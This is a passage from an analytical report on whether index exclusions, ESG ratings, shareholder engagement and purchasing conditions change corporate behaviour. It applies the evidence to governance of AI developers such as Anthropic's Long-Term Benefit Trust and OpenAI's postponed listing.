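However, companies in high-impact industries such as chemicals and oil, which faced the strictest criteria, made up 49% of the outsiders but only 5% of the members. If no high-impact company had complied, the compliance rates among the others would have been 52% for members and 46% for outsiders, a small difference. That case is unrealistic, and the effect of FTSE's pressure remained strong and statistically significant when Mackenzie and colleagues adjusted for environmental risk, industry, country and governance. Rodionova, in *Engaging on corporate social responsibility*, a doctoral thesis on the same index, estimates that FTSE's involvement doubled a company's probability of meeting the stricter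 criteria.

Many of the outsiders also had little to gain from complying. About two-thirds of them failed FTSE's separate criteria on how companies treat their stakeholders, so better environmental management alone would not have got them into the index. Among the members threatened with removal, the pressure seemed to work best on companies from industries and countries where membership was common. Mackenzie and colleagues think this is because removal would have hurt those companies more.

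Companies were more likely worried about bad publicity than about a higher cost of capital. Berk and van Binsbergen studied companies joining this index and found no significant change in their share prices. But FTSE announces every six months which companies it has removed, and several Japanese newspapers ran the story when it removed Toyota in 2007 over labour rights. LSEG, the exchange group behind the index, says that chief executives get 12 months' notice before a deletion. That gives them time to avoid the bad publicity by funding the environmental department and setting it a deadline.

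Every company that could lose its place had also heard from FTSE, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the conversations. Rodionova concludes that both helped. This limitation matters less to an investor designing a screen than to a theorist, because the investor has no reason to threaten firms without telling them how to comply.

To comply, low-impact companies (27% of the threatened members) only had to publish an environmental policy containing at least one commitment. Medium-impact companies (another 68%) needed a fuller policy and a management system with features such as documented targets, internal audits and regular reviews by managers. A research agency judged compliance from the companies' own publications and survey answers, and nobody measured whether pollution fell. Setting up audits and targets takes real work, and other research links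 such systems to better environmental performance, but some of the 49% may have changed little except their documents.

### Companies with poor ratings

Some evidence goes beyond documents. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied the environmental ratings that KLD sold to ethical investors. Companies that received poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other companies. The response came mainly from companies with cheap ways to improve and from those in strictly regulated industries.

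That fits the idea that firms change when passing costs less than failing. But strict regulation could also explain the change in another way. Regulators may have been pressing the same companies, or a poor rating may have worked partly by warning managers that a regulator was likely to fine them.

Other research suggests that attention alone has some effect. Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley tracked toxic emissions from companies that KLD began rating between 2001 and 2004 and from companies it did not rate. Chicago Booth reports that companies responded to being rated, whatever rating they received. Unrated companies also changed when more of their peers had ratings. Using unrated rivals as a comparison group would give a wrong estimate of the ratings' effect, because the rivals react too.

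A better rating does not necessarily mean better conduct. KLD listed "concerns" and "strengths" separately for each company. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that the concerns summarised past pollution fairly well, and that companies with more of them had slightly more pollution and more violations in later years. The strengths did not accurately predict later pollution or violations. Investors who rewarded strengths were therefore encouraging companies to collect ratings that said little about how much they would pollute.

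### Arms makers that gave up cluster munitions

A diversified company can pass a standard that bans a single product, because it can drop the product and keep most of its sales. Cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, are one such product. More than 100 countries have joined a 2008 treaty banning them, and many investors refuse to invest in companies that make them.

Norway's oil fund excluded the American conglomerate Textron on these grounds in 2009, but Textron kept making the weapons for another seven years. In August 2016 it announced that it would stop. In a filing to regulators, it blamed falling orders and a political climate that made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. The US government had held up deliveries to Saudi Arabia a few months earlier, after reports of civilian casualties in Yemen. The exclusion may have made Textron's decision easier, but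 the loss of orders is enough to explain it.

In 2015 Singapore's ST Engineering also said that it no longer made cluster munitions, and presented this as what a responsible manufacturer does. One would expect such a statement whether investors, weak demand or the stigma created by the treaty had led to the decision. South Korea's Hanwha instead moved its cluster-munitions business into a separate company in 2020, which took the product off the parent's books without ending production.

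### Climate targets that disappeared

Companies can also set their own standards. Thousands have announced targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions, and investors often treat these as a sign of good conduct. The targets that ended in 2020 show what happens when the deadline arrives.

In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang looked for the outcomes of emissions targets at 1,041 companies. They found that 633 reported success and 88 had failed, but they could find no outcome for the other 320 (31%). The success rate was 88% among companies that reported a result and 61% among all the companies with targets.

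Finnair is one of the companies whose targets disappeared. *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) reports that the airline's 2020 financial statements did not mention its target for that year. Finnair had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. An outsider who looked only at current targets would have thought the airline was becoming more ambitious.

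Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed. Only 26 of these companies acknowledged in their reports that the target was incomplete, and just 16 said plainly that they had missed it. News media covered three of the failures and none of the disappearances. Lu and colleagues also found no significant penalty in share prices, trading volumes, shareholder proposals, the tone of press coverage or environmental scores.

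The 88 failures may be too few to detect a small penalty for missing a target. But companies did benefit from announcing new targets, which attracted wide press coverage and which rating agencies viewed favorably. A company could therefore benefit from making a promise without any visible penalty for missing the deadline. The same has been true so far of Anthropic's pledge to pause.

### Banks that pledged net zero

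The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, founded in 2021, looked stricter. Its members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050, and had to set targets for 2030 or sooner within 18 months of joining. They also had to report their progress and eventually have an outside body check their targets. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used the European Central Bank's loan records to test whether membership changed anything. Of the 331 banking groups in the records, 34 had joined. They were mostly very large banks and made over 60% of all bank loans in Europe, so if membership had no effect, the alliance's size can't be the reason.

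The study tests whether member banks shifted lending away from the sectors they had targeted, such as oil and gas, more than non-member banks did. Suppose a member bank's lending to targeted sectors falls by 5% after it joins, while its other lending falls by 3%. If lending at non-member banks falls by 4% and 2% in the same sectors, the pledge has had no effect, because lending to targeted sectors fell two percentage points more than other lending at both kinds of bank. Some of the tests also compare loans from member and non-member banks to the same borrower, which rules out the possibility that the borrower simply wanted less money.

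Member banks did not cut lending to the sectors they had targeted. The estimates rule out an effect larger than 2.6%, or 4% for mining, oil and gas companies. Interest rates for these borrowers did not change, and members did not increase their financing of renewable power faster than other banks. Their borrowers also did not become more likely to set climate targets or cut their officially verified emissions.

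After joining, member banks gained an average of more than half a notch in their overall rating from the agency MSCI (the step from AA to AAA is one notch). Their environmental score rose by 0.77 points on a scale from 1 to 10. An investor who screened banks by these ratings would have rewarded the pledge without getting any change in lending.

Two or three years may be too short to judge a promise about 2030, but the alliance didn't last long enough for a fairer test. Members began to leave after Donald Trump won the 2024 presidential election, as TerraDaily reports, and it ceased operations in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025). The coal policies that Green and Vallee studied had more effect. They named particular loans a bank would no longer make, so a loan officer could tell at the time whether a deal broke the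 policy. A bank that has promised to reach net zero by 2050 can approve almost any single loan and still claim to be on track.

The Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, made an even vaguer promise. In August 2019, 181 of them signed a statement committing their companies to serve customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School contacted the companies to ask who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, only one said its board had. Boards normally approve major changes in how a company is run, so the chief executives probably did not expect the statement to cause one. Some may have believed their companies already lived up to it, and the wording was too general for anyone to prove them wrong.

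### When raters disagree

Many investors buy ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, and require a minimum score rather than setting a standard of their own. But rating agencies often disagree about the same company. MIT Sloan gives an average correlation of 0.61 among the scores of five leading agencies. If scores follow a bell curve, two agencies with that correlation would put about 29% of companies on opposite sides of a pass mark set at the median.

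Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2019), in *Aggregate Confusion*, traced the disagreement to its sources:

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share of the divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits | 56% |
| Scope | One agency counts lobbying, another ignores it | 38% |
| Weight | Both count lobbying, but one thinks it matters more | 6% |

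The small share for weight is surprising, because arguments about ratings are often about values. Most of the divergence comes from agencies that try to measure the same thing and get different results. Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company influences the scores it gives that company on particular topics. A company with a bad reputation could therefore fix its safety record and see little change in its safety score.

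Disagreement among agencies shrinks the reward for improving. In the invented example above, passing was worth $10 million a year, and firms up to 20 points below the line had reason to improve. Suppose the same investors are split evenly among four agencies, and work done to satisfy one agency does not count with the other three. Passing with any one agency is then worth $2.5 million, so only firms within five points of that agency's line have reason to improve. The firm at 58 still improves, but the firm at 45 no longer does. Real agencies' standards overlap, so the actual loss is smaller, but it is largest for the firms with the most work to do.

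Companies can also respond by advertising whichever rating is most favorable. Making all the agencies use one method would stop that, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against it because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could still manipulate, and end the search for better ones. An investor can avoid much of the problem by screening on a specific practice, such as whether an independent laboratory tested the product, instead of the overall score. This approach would also suit the screening of AI developers, since their raters already disagree about which is best.

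### Lines, deadlines, checkers and consequences

The cases where firms changed their conduct differ from the failures in how the standard worked in practice.

| Standard | Clear line | Deadline | Who checked | Consequence of failing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTSE4Good's 2002 criteria | Yes | 2005 | Outside research agency | Publicly announced removal | 49% of threatened members complied, against 23% of outsiders |
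| Banks' limits on coal lending | Yes, in the strictest policies | Often immediate | The bank, for each loan | No loan | Exposed owners closed more coal plants |
| Companies' climate targets for 2020 | Yes | 2020 | Usually nobody | None visible | 31% of companies reported no outcome |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Each bank set its own | 2030 and 2050 | Mostly the bank itself | Possible removal for not reporting | No measurable change in lending |
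| Business Roundtable statement | No | None | Nobody | None | One company in 48 reported board approval |

A clear standard and a deadline were not enough for the 2020 climate targets, because hardly anyone checked the results. Checking would not have been enough either if investors had ignored a company's failure. FTSE4Good had all four features: a clear standard, a deadline, checks and a penalty, and the penalty was only a lost listing and some bad press.

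Cost may explain part of the pattern, though. FTSE asked for policies, audits and reports, which a large company can produce without losing sales. Meeting an emissions target or dropping an oil client can cost far more, and public removal from an index might not have been enough to make firms do it. Similarly, an AI developer could pay for outside testing with a small part of its revenue, but getting it to hold back a profitable model for a year would take a much larger penalty.

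## Shareholder engagement and voting

An investor who refuses to hold a company's shares gives up the right to vote on how the company is run, a right that shareholders who engage with the company keep. Economists call engagement "voice" and selling or boycotting "exit", terms from Albert Hirschman's 1970 work.

### From a private letter to a public vote

Engagement usually begins in private. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2012) describes how a large asset manager persuaded an unnamed American company to report on its social and environmental conduct. The manager raised the idea with the company's vice president for investor relations in March 2005, sent a detailed letter in August and left a voicemail in October. In November it joined several other institutions in filing a shareholder proposal, a written request to the company that shareholders vote on at the annual meeting.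 The company then agreed to publish a report, and the investors withdrew the proposal. The report came out in May 2006, fourteen months after the first conversation.

If the company doesn't give way, the proposal goes to a vote and will probably fail. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, report that 3% of environmental and social proposals won a majority in 2016, 12% in 2020 and 20% in the first half of 2021. Even when social-responsibility proposals passed, companies carried out only half of them, according to research cited by Saint-Jean (2022) in *Exit or Voice?*.

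If directors ignore an investor's request, the investor can vote against them, which puts their seats at risk. As a last step, the investor can threaten to sell its shares, though it would lose its votes by selling. Gantchev and colleagues' study of bad publicity suggests that this threat can worry managers whose pay depends on the share price, provided that many other investors might sell too.

### Why a vote can achieve more than a sale

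Broccardo and colleagues argue that shareholders who care only slightly about other people can clean up a company by voting, but not by selling. In their model, a company does harm worth h and could prevent it by spending d. Preventing the harm benefits society if h is larger than d. Each investor gives other people's welfare a weight λ between 0 and 1, so an investor with a λ of 0.01 would give up $1 to bring others $100. An investor who owns a fraction s of the company votes to prevent the harm if

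λ × [h − (1 − s) × d] > s × d

The right-hand side is the investor's own share of the cost. The term in brackets is everyone else's gain, which is the harm avoided minus the cost to the other shareholders.

In 1984, for example, the chemical company DuPont could either burn a toxic waste product called PFOA or release it into the Ohio River. Burning it would have cost $19 million and prevented about $350 million of harm, but DuPont released it into the river. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of the company at the time. Broccardo and colleagues compare the family's position with that of someone who has $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market. They stress that the calculation is hypothetical and that they have no evidence the family took part in the decision.

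| Shareholder | Share of DuPont | Own loss from incineration | Gain to everyone else | Weight on others needed to vote for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronfman family | 20% | $3.8 million | $335 million | About 1% |
| Investor with $500,000 in the whole market | 0.000001% | $0.19 | $331 million | Less than a billionth |

Almost anyone would pay 19 cents to prevent that much harm. If a majority votes for incineration, every shareholder pays, including those who voted against it.

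Selling works differently because each seller alone bears the loss from a less balanced portfolio, and other investors' purchases cancel out much of the effect, as in the model of Heinkel and colleagues. In the model, nobody sells unless the harm, multiplied by the weight λ that the most public-spirited investors give it, is at least three-quarters of the cost of preventing it. With DuPont's figures, those investors would need a λ of about 4% to sell, tens of millions of times the λ a diversified investor needs to vote for incineration.

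If most shareholders give other people no weight, a vote changes nothing, and a concerned minority may do better by selling their shares. Voters also need to count the cost to other shareholders, because those who look only at the harm will approve measures that cost more than they save.

The model also assumes that everyone knows how large the harm and the cost are. This was roughly true of incinerating a known chemical, at least in hindsight, but nobody can put an agreed figure on the harm an AI developer would prevent by testing a model for another month. Two shareholders with the same values could easily vote in opposite ways, and the managers who know most about the risk may have reasons not to share what they know.

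Shareholders need a proposal to vote on, and filing one costs money that no small investor will want to spend alone. Broccardo and colleagues suggest that a fund could file proposals and charge its clients a fee for doing so. Funds already cast most votes because they hold most shares, so the outcome depends largely on whether they know and follow their clients' wishes. The asset manager BlackRock has begun to let some of its investors decide how it votes for them. Saint-Jean cites less encouraging research finding that funds that call themselves socially responsible tended to support environmental and social proposals when the result was not close, but not when their own votes might have decided it. This pattern could mislead an investor who chooses a fund by its voting record.

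Broccardo and colleagues accept that selling shares has one clear advantage over voting, which is publicity. A divestment campaign can make the news every time a famous institution joins, while a vote makes the news at most twice, when the company announces it and when the ballots are counted. The repeated coverage may change the minds of people who didn't care before.

### How often companies agree

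The company that published a report in 2006 was one of 613 American companies that the same asset manager engaged between 1999 and 2009. Dimson and colleagues obtained the manager's internal records, which covered 2,152 sequences of contact, each about a single issue. The manager recorded 17.8% of these as successes, meaning that the company had done what the manager asked. Success typically took two or three contacts and about a year.

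Companies agreed to 24% of requests about corporate governance, 18% of those about environmental management and 17% of those about labour standards. They agreed to fewer than 10% of requests about human rights, public health or sustainability reporting. Some of the later requests that were counted as failures were still unresolved when the data ended in mid-2009.

The manager owned on average only 0.1% of the companies it approached, and owning more did not make success more likely. Large companies in industries that advertise heavily and companies with plenty of cash were more likely to agree to its requests. Dimson and colleagues conclude that the manager's influence came from companies' concern for their reputations, and hardly at all from its votes. If so, this kind of engagement should work best on an AI developer that sells its products partly on a reputation for safety.

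Tamas Barko, Martijn Cremers and Luc Renneboog studied a European investment manager's engagements with 660 companies worldwide from 2005 to 2014. The manager counted 59% of its 847 cases as successes, according to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Investor Activism Affects Corporate Social Responsibility*. It was less likely to succeed when it asked for a material change in the company than when it asked for more information. It was also less likely to succeed at companies with a large controlling shareholder.

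The difference between 18% and 59% probably doesn't mean the European manager was three times as persuasive, because its records included only completed cases, whereas Dimson and colleagues counted unfinished ones as failures. Each manager also set its own requests and judged whether companies had met them, so one that asks for little can have a high success rate.

Barko and colleagues also looked at ratings from an outside agency. Poor ratings improved during the engagement, while good ratings fell, perhaps because the manager had exposed hidden problems. Unusually low or high ratings also tend to move back towards the average without any engagement. They reduced this problem by comparing each company with others that had similar ratings, size and profitability, but they still measured ratings, not conduct.

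### Changes that would have happened anyway

A success rate also counts companies that would have made the change without being asked, and neither set of records shows how many there were. The number can be large. In the FTSE4Good comparison by Mackenzie and colleagues, 23% of the companies that FTSE did not contact met the new criteria anyway.

Managers also choose which requests to accept, and they have most reason to accept those that are cheap or good for business. Dimson and colleagues call this "management filtering". It could explain one of their main findings, that companies' shares beat the market by 4.4% in the year after a successful engagement began and did not move after an unsuccessful one. The requests that managers accepted may have been the profitable ones.

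To test this, Dimson and colleagues assumed that well-governed companies would be better at spotting profitable requests, and so should see larger share price gains. They found no such pattern and concluded that filtering was unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the test is indirect, and the governance scores they used depend heavily on takeover defences, which may have little to do with how well managers judge a request for a report.

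A company may have to change very little for an investor to count an engagement as a success. After a British retailer banned products made with unsustainable palm oil, the European manager asked a large French cosmetics company about its own use of the oil. The company replied that it used very little and already bought it from sustainable sources. The manager asked it to say so on its website and closed the case as a success when it did, although the company had not changed how it bought palm oil.

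When a company changes after an investor engages with it, pressure from others may be part of the reason. Nearly half of the engagements that Dimson and colleagues studied followed public news about the company within the previous week, some of it on the same subject. In one case, a technology company announced new environmental commitments after the asset manager had contacted it three times. Greenpeace had also been demanding action from the company, and the company's shareholders were about to vote on two environmental proposals. It is impossible to tell from the manager's records which of these pressures mattered.

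Some evidence concerns activists who asked for physical changes, which cost more than publishing a web page. Broccardo and colleagues cite research on individual industrial plants, which found that companies released fewer toxic chemicals and less greenhouse gas after environmental activists targeted them with shareholder proposals.

### Funds that hold bad companies and vote against managers

Saint-Jean compared voice and exit directly, using data on 252 American fund companies and 1,103 firms from 2015 to 2020. He measured each fund company's use of exit by whether it put more money into firms with high environmental, social and governance scores, after allowing for size, profitability and other characteristics. He measured its use of voice by how often it voted for social-responsibility proposals that managers opposed. This gave four groups:

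| | Often votes for proposals that managers oppose | Rarely does |
|---|---|---|
| Favours firms with high scores | Green activists | Green non-activists, who rely on the threat to sell |
| Favours firms with low scores | Brown activists | Brown non-activists |

Like Heath and colleagues, Saint-Jean looked for changes in funds' influence that were unrelated to the firms' conduct. When clients withdraw more than 2% of a fund's money in a month, the fund has to sell shares. He used estimates of what each fund would have had to sell, rather than its actual sales, because a manager short of cash might choose to drop the worst-behaved firms first. He counted the firms that received bad publicity about their social conduct over the following months.

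When withdrawals would have forced brown activists to sell 1% of a firm's shares, the probability of bad publicity in the next ten months rose by 1%. Among firms with the lowest social scores, it rose by 5%, and the effect lasted more than 15 months. The other three groups had no detectable effect. The lack of effect among green funds agrees with Heath and colleagues' findings.

This evidence weakly supports voice over exit. Only one of the four groups had an effect, and only on social news, not on environmental or governance news. Green activists voted much like brown activists but had no measurable effect, perhaps because their firms had less to fix. The effect is also small for such a large sale. Brown activists would rarely sell 1% of a company in a month, because all four groups together held 15% to 20% of the market and green funds controlled most of that money. A firm can also misbehave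 without attracting publicity.

If the finding is right, it is a problem for exclusion, because the funds that made a difference were those that held shares in badly behaved firms and voted against their managers. An investor who excludes every developer with a poor safety record can vote only at developers with better records, where shareholder pressure is least needed.

### When founders hold the votes

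Shareholders cannot win a vote if somebody else controls a majority. Broccardo and colleagues give Mark Zuckerberg's control of Facebook, now Meta, as an example. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, but the company resisted and they could not outvote Zuckerberg. They had identified a serious risk to the company as well as to children. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

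Anthropic's arrangement is more complicated because it gives power over the board to a trust. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, appoints four of its seven directors. The seven co-founders hold a single special share, through a company called Founder LLC, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. These include the election of the remaining three directors and shareholder proposals generally, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* sets out the five classes of shares:

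| Holder | Voting rights |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors, and generally votes on nothing else |
| Co-founders (Class F) | 50.1% of votes on general matters |
| Other employees (Class E) | Votes on limited matters |
| Strategic business partners (Class N) | No general votes |
| Public investors (Class A) | One vote per share |

Suppose a pension fund proposes requiring Anthropic to let an outside laboratory test every model before release. Without the founders' support, the proposal would fail with 49.9% of the vote even if everyone else voted for it. A proposal to release models faster would also fail without their support.

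The case for this arrangement starts with events at OpenAI in November 2023. The board, which had no duty to maximise shareholders' profits, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive because it had lost confidence in him. Within five days, pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with equity had brought him back, and two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and that its general counsel said it could not.

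If most investors want fast growth, giving them votes would put pressure on any director who supported a costly delay. Anthropic's directors don't face that pressure. The company warns in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt its financial performance and share value. It is also a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's business arm. Under Broccardo and colleagues' theory, society loses little when selfish investors have no vote, because they would not have voted to prevent harm.

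But the same structure shuts out investors who want more safety than the founders do. Broccardo and colleagues predict that founders will want such barriers, because a company is worth less when it is first sold if socially minded shareholders can push it into costly reforms. Anthropic's stated motive is the opposite, though investors have to take it on trust. It says the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

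The founders' wealth gives some reason to doubt that they would vote for a delay. Each owns more than 1% of the company, so each would bear over a million times as much of the cost as the small diversified investor in the DuPont example. Like the Bronfmans, they would need to care far more about other people than that investor would to vote for the same measure. They may well care that much, and their pledge to give 80% of their equity to charity greatly reduces what a delay would cost them personally.

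The structure therefore protects whatever the founders and the trust decide. Its effect on safety depends on whether they are more careful than the average investor. At OpenAI, Altman's supporters defeated the board without a shareholder vote, because Microsoft had money that OpenAI needed and employees could have left. Anthropic's special shares protect it against losing a vote, but not against that kind of pressure.

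### Whether the trust can stop a release

The trust cannot directly dismiss Amodei as chief executive, but it can replace four directors, and a new board majority could then act against him. This power is strong but slow, so it is better suited to changing a company's direction than to stopping an imminent release.

Management normally makes decisions about releases. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that under the Responsible Scaling Policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether risks are acceptable. The board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. Williams and Freund expected Anthropic to use that argument to avoid a pause, so the requirement covers an important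 case. But management doesn't need the trust's approval to release a model it thinks is safe in its own right.

The founders and other shareholders can also abolish the trust, though NPR reports that all seven founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights would have to agree. A single founder could therefore block the abolition. Tallarita told NPR that if the trust's directors wanted to delay a model for a couple of months to run extra tests, the founders and employees could join forces and neutralise the trust's control.

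Outside investors can do little to defend the trust. Sharma notes that to enforce the trust agreement in court, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and must keep them until the case ends. The 10% is calculated without the shares of the trust and the founders. At a company worth about $1.5 trillion, that stake would probably cost around $100 billion, close to a third of the assets of New York City's pension funds. An investor who first bought shares in the November 2026 offering could not qualify until November 2027, however large the holding. The trustees and the company can also enforce the agreement, but in a dispute over safety they might be the ones breaking it.

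Outsiders can't win a vote or easily sue, so they have to rely on persuasion. Sharma suggests asking the board who can stop a release, what evidence would make them do it, and what happens to a manager who goes ahead anyway, because these questions would be hard to answer vaguely. He also proposes that the finance chief work out the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves each launch. These requests take little effort to meet, and companies in the engagement studies often granted requests of this kind. A public answer would give investors something to check later, but not the power to enforce it.

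### Why OpenAI postponed its listing

In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic, OpenAI filed preliminary papers to go public, but Altman said in September that the company had delayed the plan. According to Mint (2026), he later told OpenAI's developer conference that the company would not go public until it could make confident claims about the safety of its increasingly capable models. He said that listing during major changes in what models can do and the safety they require could push the company to put investors' expectations first.

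Altman's admission implies that ordinary shareholders would make OpenAI less safe, which supports the view that AI developers need protection from their investors. He may have had other reasons to avoid a listing. It would have required OpenAI to publish a detailed prospectus, and technology shares had fallen sharply that autumn. If shareholder votes had been his only worry, he could have chosen a structure like Anthropic's, but even founders with a majority of the votes see the share price every day.

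Staying private does not free OpenAI from investors' expectations either. Mint reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and investors who pay that price will expect rapid growth too. The delay mainly changes which investors can apply pressure. Pension funds that might have bought shares and filed proposals about safety will have to wait, while the few institutions invited into the private round can still ask for safety conditions before they invest.

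## Purchasing conditions: evidence from other industries

A customer can influence a supplier by writing conditions into the contract and buying from someone else if the supplier refuses them. It doesn't need to own shares or win votes to do this.

When a customer stops buying, the supplier loses revenue, which usually hurts more than a slightly higher cost of capital. Consider a hypothetical firm with $1 billion of capital and $1 billion of yearly sales. By Berk and van Binsbergen's formula, if investors who own 60% of all wealth refused to hold its shares, its capital would cost about $3.3 million more a year. A customer that buys a tenth of its output, at a profit margin of 30%, brings in $30 million of profit a year. Even if the firm could replace half of that business, losing the customer would cost it $15 million a year, more than four times as much as the investors' boycott.

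The loss also falls on one contract with one supplier, so the supplier knows exactly what it will lose and why. Unlike someone who has sold a company's shares, a buyer can require access to the supplier's records and premises during the contract to check compliance, and can end the contract if the supplier breaks its terms.

### Barring a supplier or marking it down

A purchasing condition can either be pass/fail, which excludes suppliers that don't meet it, or give a scoring advantage to those that do. For example, a city might score bids out of 100 and award 10 of those points for independent safety testing. Supplier A has paid for the testing and gets 78 points for everything else, for a total of 88. Supplier B hasn't paid for the testing and loses with 85. But B could cut its price enough to gain four points and win with 89, without any testing. Under a pass/fail condition, B would have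 to have its product tested or drop out.

The pass/fail condition is stricter, but it can leave the city with few bidders and high prices. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that a scoring advantage is often more powerful at first, because suppliers adapt before anyone announces a requirement. This is plausible when bids are close. Once every serious bidder has the credential, it gives none of them an advantage over the others, but a bidder without it has little chance of winning.

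Either kind of condition can reach companies that never deal with the buyer. In a flow-down, the main contractor must put the same duty into its contracts with suppliers. Tillipman points out that main contractors have reason to do this even when it isn't required, because they certify to the government that they are meeting the contract's terms, and a failure further down the supply chain can make that certification false. The contractor may then face a claim under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

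### Fair hiring as a contract term

The longest-running American example is Executive Order 11246, which President Lyndon Johnson issued in 1965. It required federal agencies to include a ban on employment discrimination in their contracts, and required contractors to include the same ban in their subcontracts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246* (2025), the clauses gave the Department of Labor access to contractors' premises and records. Contractors that violated the clauses could have their contracts terminated or be debarred, which meant they were barred from future federal business.

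Firms with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more also had to write an affirmative action plan and update it every year. In it, the firm compared its workforce with the qualified workers available locally and set goals and timetables for closing any gap. The department judged firms on whether they had made a "good faith" effort, and did not require them to reach their goals.

Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, studied the order's effect on black workers using the yearly workforce reports that large employers filed between 1978 and 2004. To guard against a selection effect, he used the dates on which firms first gained and finally lost contractor status, which he argues depend mainly on what the government happens to be buying. His main sample is 36,030 workplaces whose firms went through both changes, which he compared with about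 160,000 workplaces whose firms were never contractors.

Before the first contract, the black share of employees at future contractors was not rising relative to the comparison group. It then began to rise, and after five years it was about 0.8 percentage points higher. The average workplace had 170 employees, so this means one or two more black employees per workplace. The change is larger than it sounds, because a rise of 0.8 to 1.3 points across the whole American workforce would have closed the gap in joblessness between black and white people in that period.

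The share kept growing after the obligation ended, rising by another 0.8 points in the five years after a workplace was last under contract. Miller thinks the rule led employers to invest in better ways of judging applicants, for instance by training personnel staff, developing job tests or building links with schools and employment agencies. An employer that has paid for these has little reason to abandon them. He calls his evidence for this explanation suggestive and cannot rule out others, such as managers revising their beliefs about black workers.

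The hope of another contract does not seem to explain why firms kept going, since former contractors that later won one had been no more persistent than those that didn't. A more serious doubt is that a first federal contract could lead a growing firm to professionalise its hiring regardless of the clause. But Miller found that changes in size and in the mix of jobs did not explain the result. Firms with several sites, which were historically more likely to be audited, also improved more, which suggests that the clause itself had an effect.

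The contractors' response is surprising because the risk of punishment was so small. The department reviewed about 1% of covered workplaces in 2004. By 2001 it had debarred only 43 of the more than 500,000 companies that had held contracts since 1972, and about 60% of those later returned, typically after nine and a half months. An employer that weighed the expected loss accurately would have done very little. Either contractors overestimated the risk, or changing how they hired cost little. They carried on after their contracts ended, which suggests that it cost little, at least once they had made the initial investment.

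### Why the estimates differ

In *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women*, Kurtulus (2015) found much smaller effects in similar data on more than 100,000 firms from 1973 to 2003. On average, becoming a contractor raised the share of black women by 0.041 percentage points and the share of black men by 0.040. Native Americans also gained slightly. Hispanic and Asian workers saw no detectable benefit, and the share of white women fell by 0.122 percentage points.

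Miller argues that methods like this one understate the effect because it lasts beyond the contract. Suppose that black workers make up 14% of a firm's employees before its contract and 15% during and after it. If the periods before and after are equally long, the average outside the contract is 14.5%, and comparing that with the contract years shows only half of the true gain. Miller and Kurtulus agree on the main point, though, since Kurtulus also found no reversal in the first two years after a contract ended.

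Kurtulus's and Miller's findings differ more on enforcement. In Kurtulus's data, contractors' lead over other firms grew fastest in the 1970s and early 1980s, and progress slowed or stopped after the Reagan administration weakened enforcement. The office that enforced the order lost a fifth of its budget and a tenth of its staff between 1979 and 1985. The slowdown fits the idea that inspections mattered, although the easiest gains may have come first. Miller's method shows substantial gains after the cuts as well.

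By the 2000s the effect seems to have disappeared. Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor (2022), in *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, linked contract and audit records to the job histories of workers in 19 states from 2001 to 2014. Estimates in an early draft imply that becoming a contractor raised the minority share of employees by at most 0.65%, whereas Miller found a gain for black workers of about 6% of the starting share. Firms with contracts just large enough to require an affirmative action plan did no better than firms just below the threshold. The rule also had no effect at firms that employed far fewer minority workers than their local labour market would suggest, so the lack of effect was not because firms had already done what the rule required.

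Even audits made no measurable difference. Amano-Patiño and colleagues describe a "disconnect" at audited workplaces between complying with the law as written and making changes that affected the workforce. In their draft, they partly blame a 28% cut in the enforcement office's staff between 2001 and 2010, and they welcome a later increase in its budget. But if a firm can pass an audit with a good plan and no change in its hiring, more audits of the same kind would achieve little.

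### Green town halls and private builders

A public buyer can also influence companies that have no contract with it. Between 2001 and 2008, several dozen Californian cities adopted green building policies, most of which required new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard. That standard was nearly always LEED, a certificate that awards points for a building's design. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) examines whether private developers also began to build to the standard, though they were not required to.

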